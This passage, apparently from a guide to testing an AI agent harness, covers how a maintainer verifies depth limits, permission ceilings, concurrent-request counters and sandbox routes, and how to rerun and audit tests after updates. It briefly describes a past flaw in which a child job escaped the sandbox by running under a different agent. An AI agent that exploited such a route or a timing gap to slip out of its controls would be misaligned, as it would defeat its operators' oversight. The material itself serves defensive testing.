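The maintainer can test the harness's own rules without hundreds of identical runs. The depth check compares two whole numbers and always gives the same answer for the same numbers, so the maintainer can read the code and test values just below, at and just above the depth limit. Testing a model is harder because an issue can contain almost any text up to the length limit, and the same text can lead to different actions.

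Some rules are small enough to test completely. The converter's ceiling contains eight rights, so a job can request 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which makes 1,024 requests for four jobs. A short program can send them all and compare each result with the formula's, then try a few requests for rights outside the ceiling, such as a shell.

Timing needs more careful testing because a counter that works when requests arrive one at a time can fail when two arrive almost simultaneously. The maintainer should read the code that reserves a place and send many requests at once, although passing this test doesn't rule out a rarer fault. The sandbox also depends on the operating system and virtualisation software, which the maintainer can't test completely.

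Even a correct check protects only the routes that pass through it. For example, the early OpenClaw flaw let a child escape the sandbox by running under a different agent, so a test that used the same agent for parent and child would have missed it. The maintainer therefore has to repeat the rights and depth tests for every route in the map that can start a job.

Updates can change those routes or the default limits, so the maintainer should rerun all the tests after changing the harness, the agent software or the platform's settings. In Agentic Workflows, the operator can also compare a new run with an earlier one. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a report that lists new network destinations, previously blocked connections that the firewall now allows, and changes in tool use.
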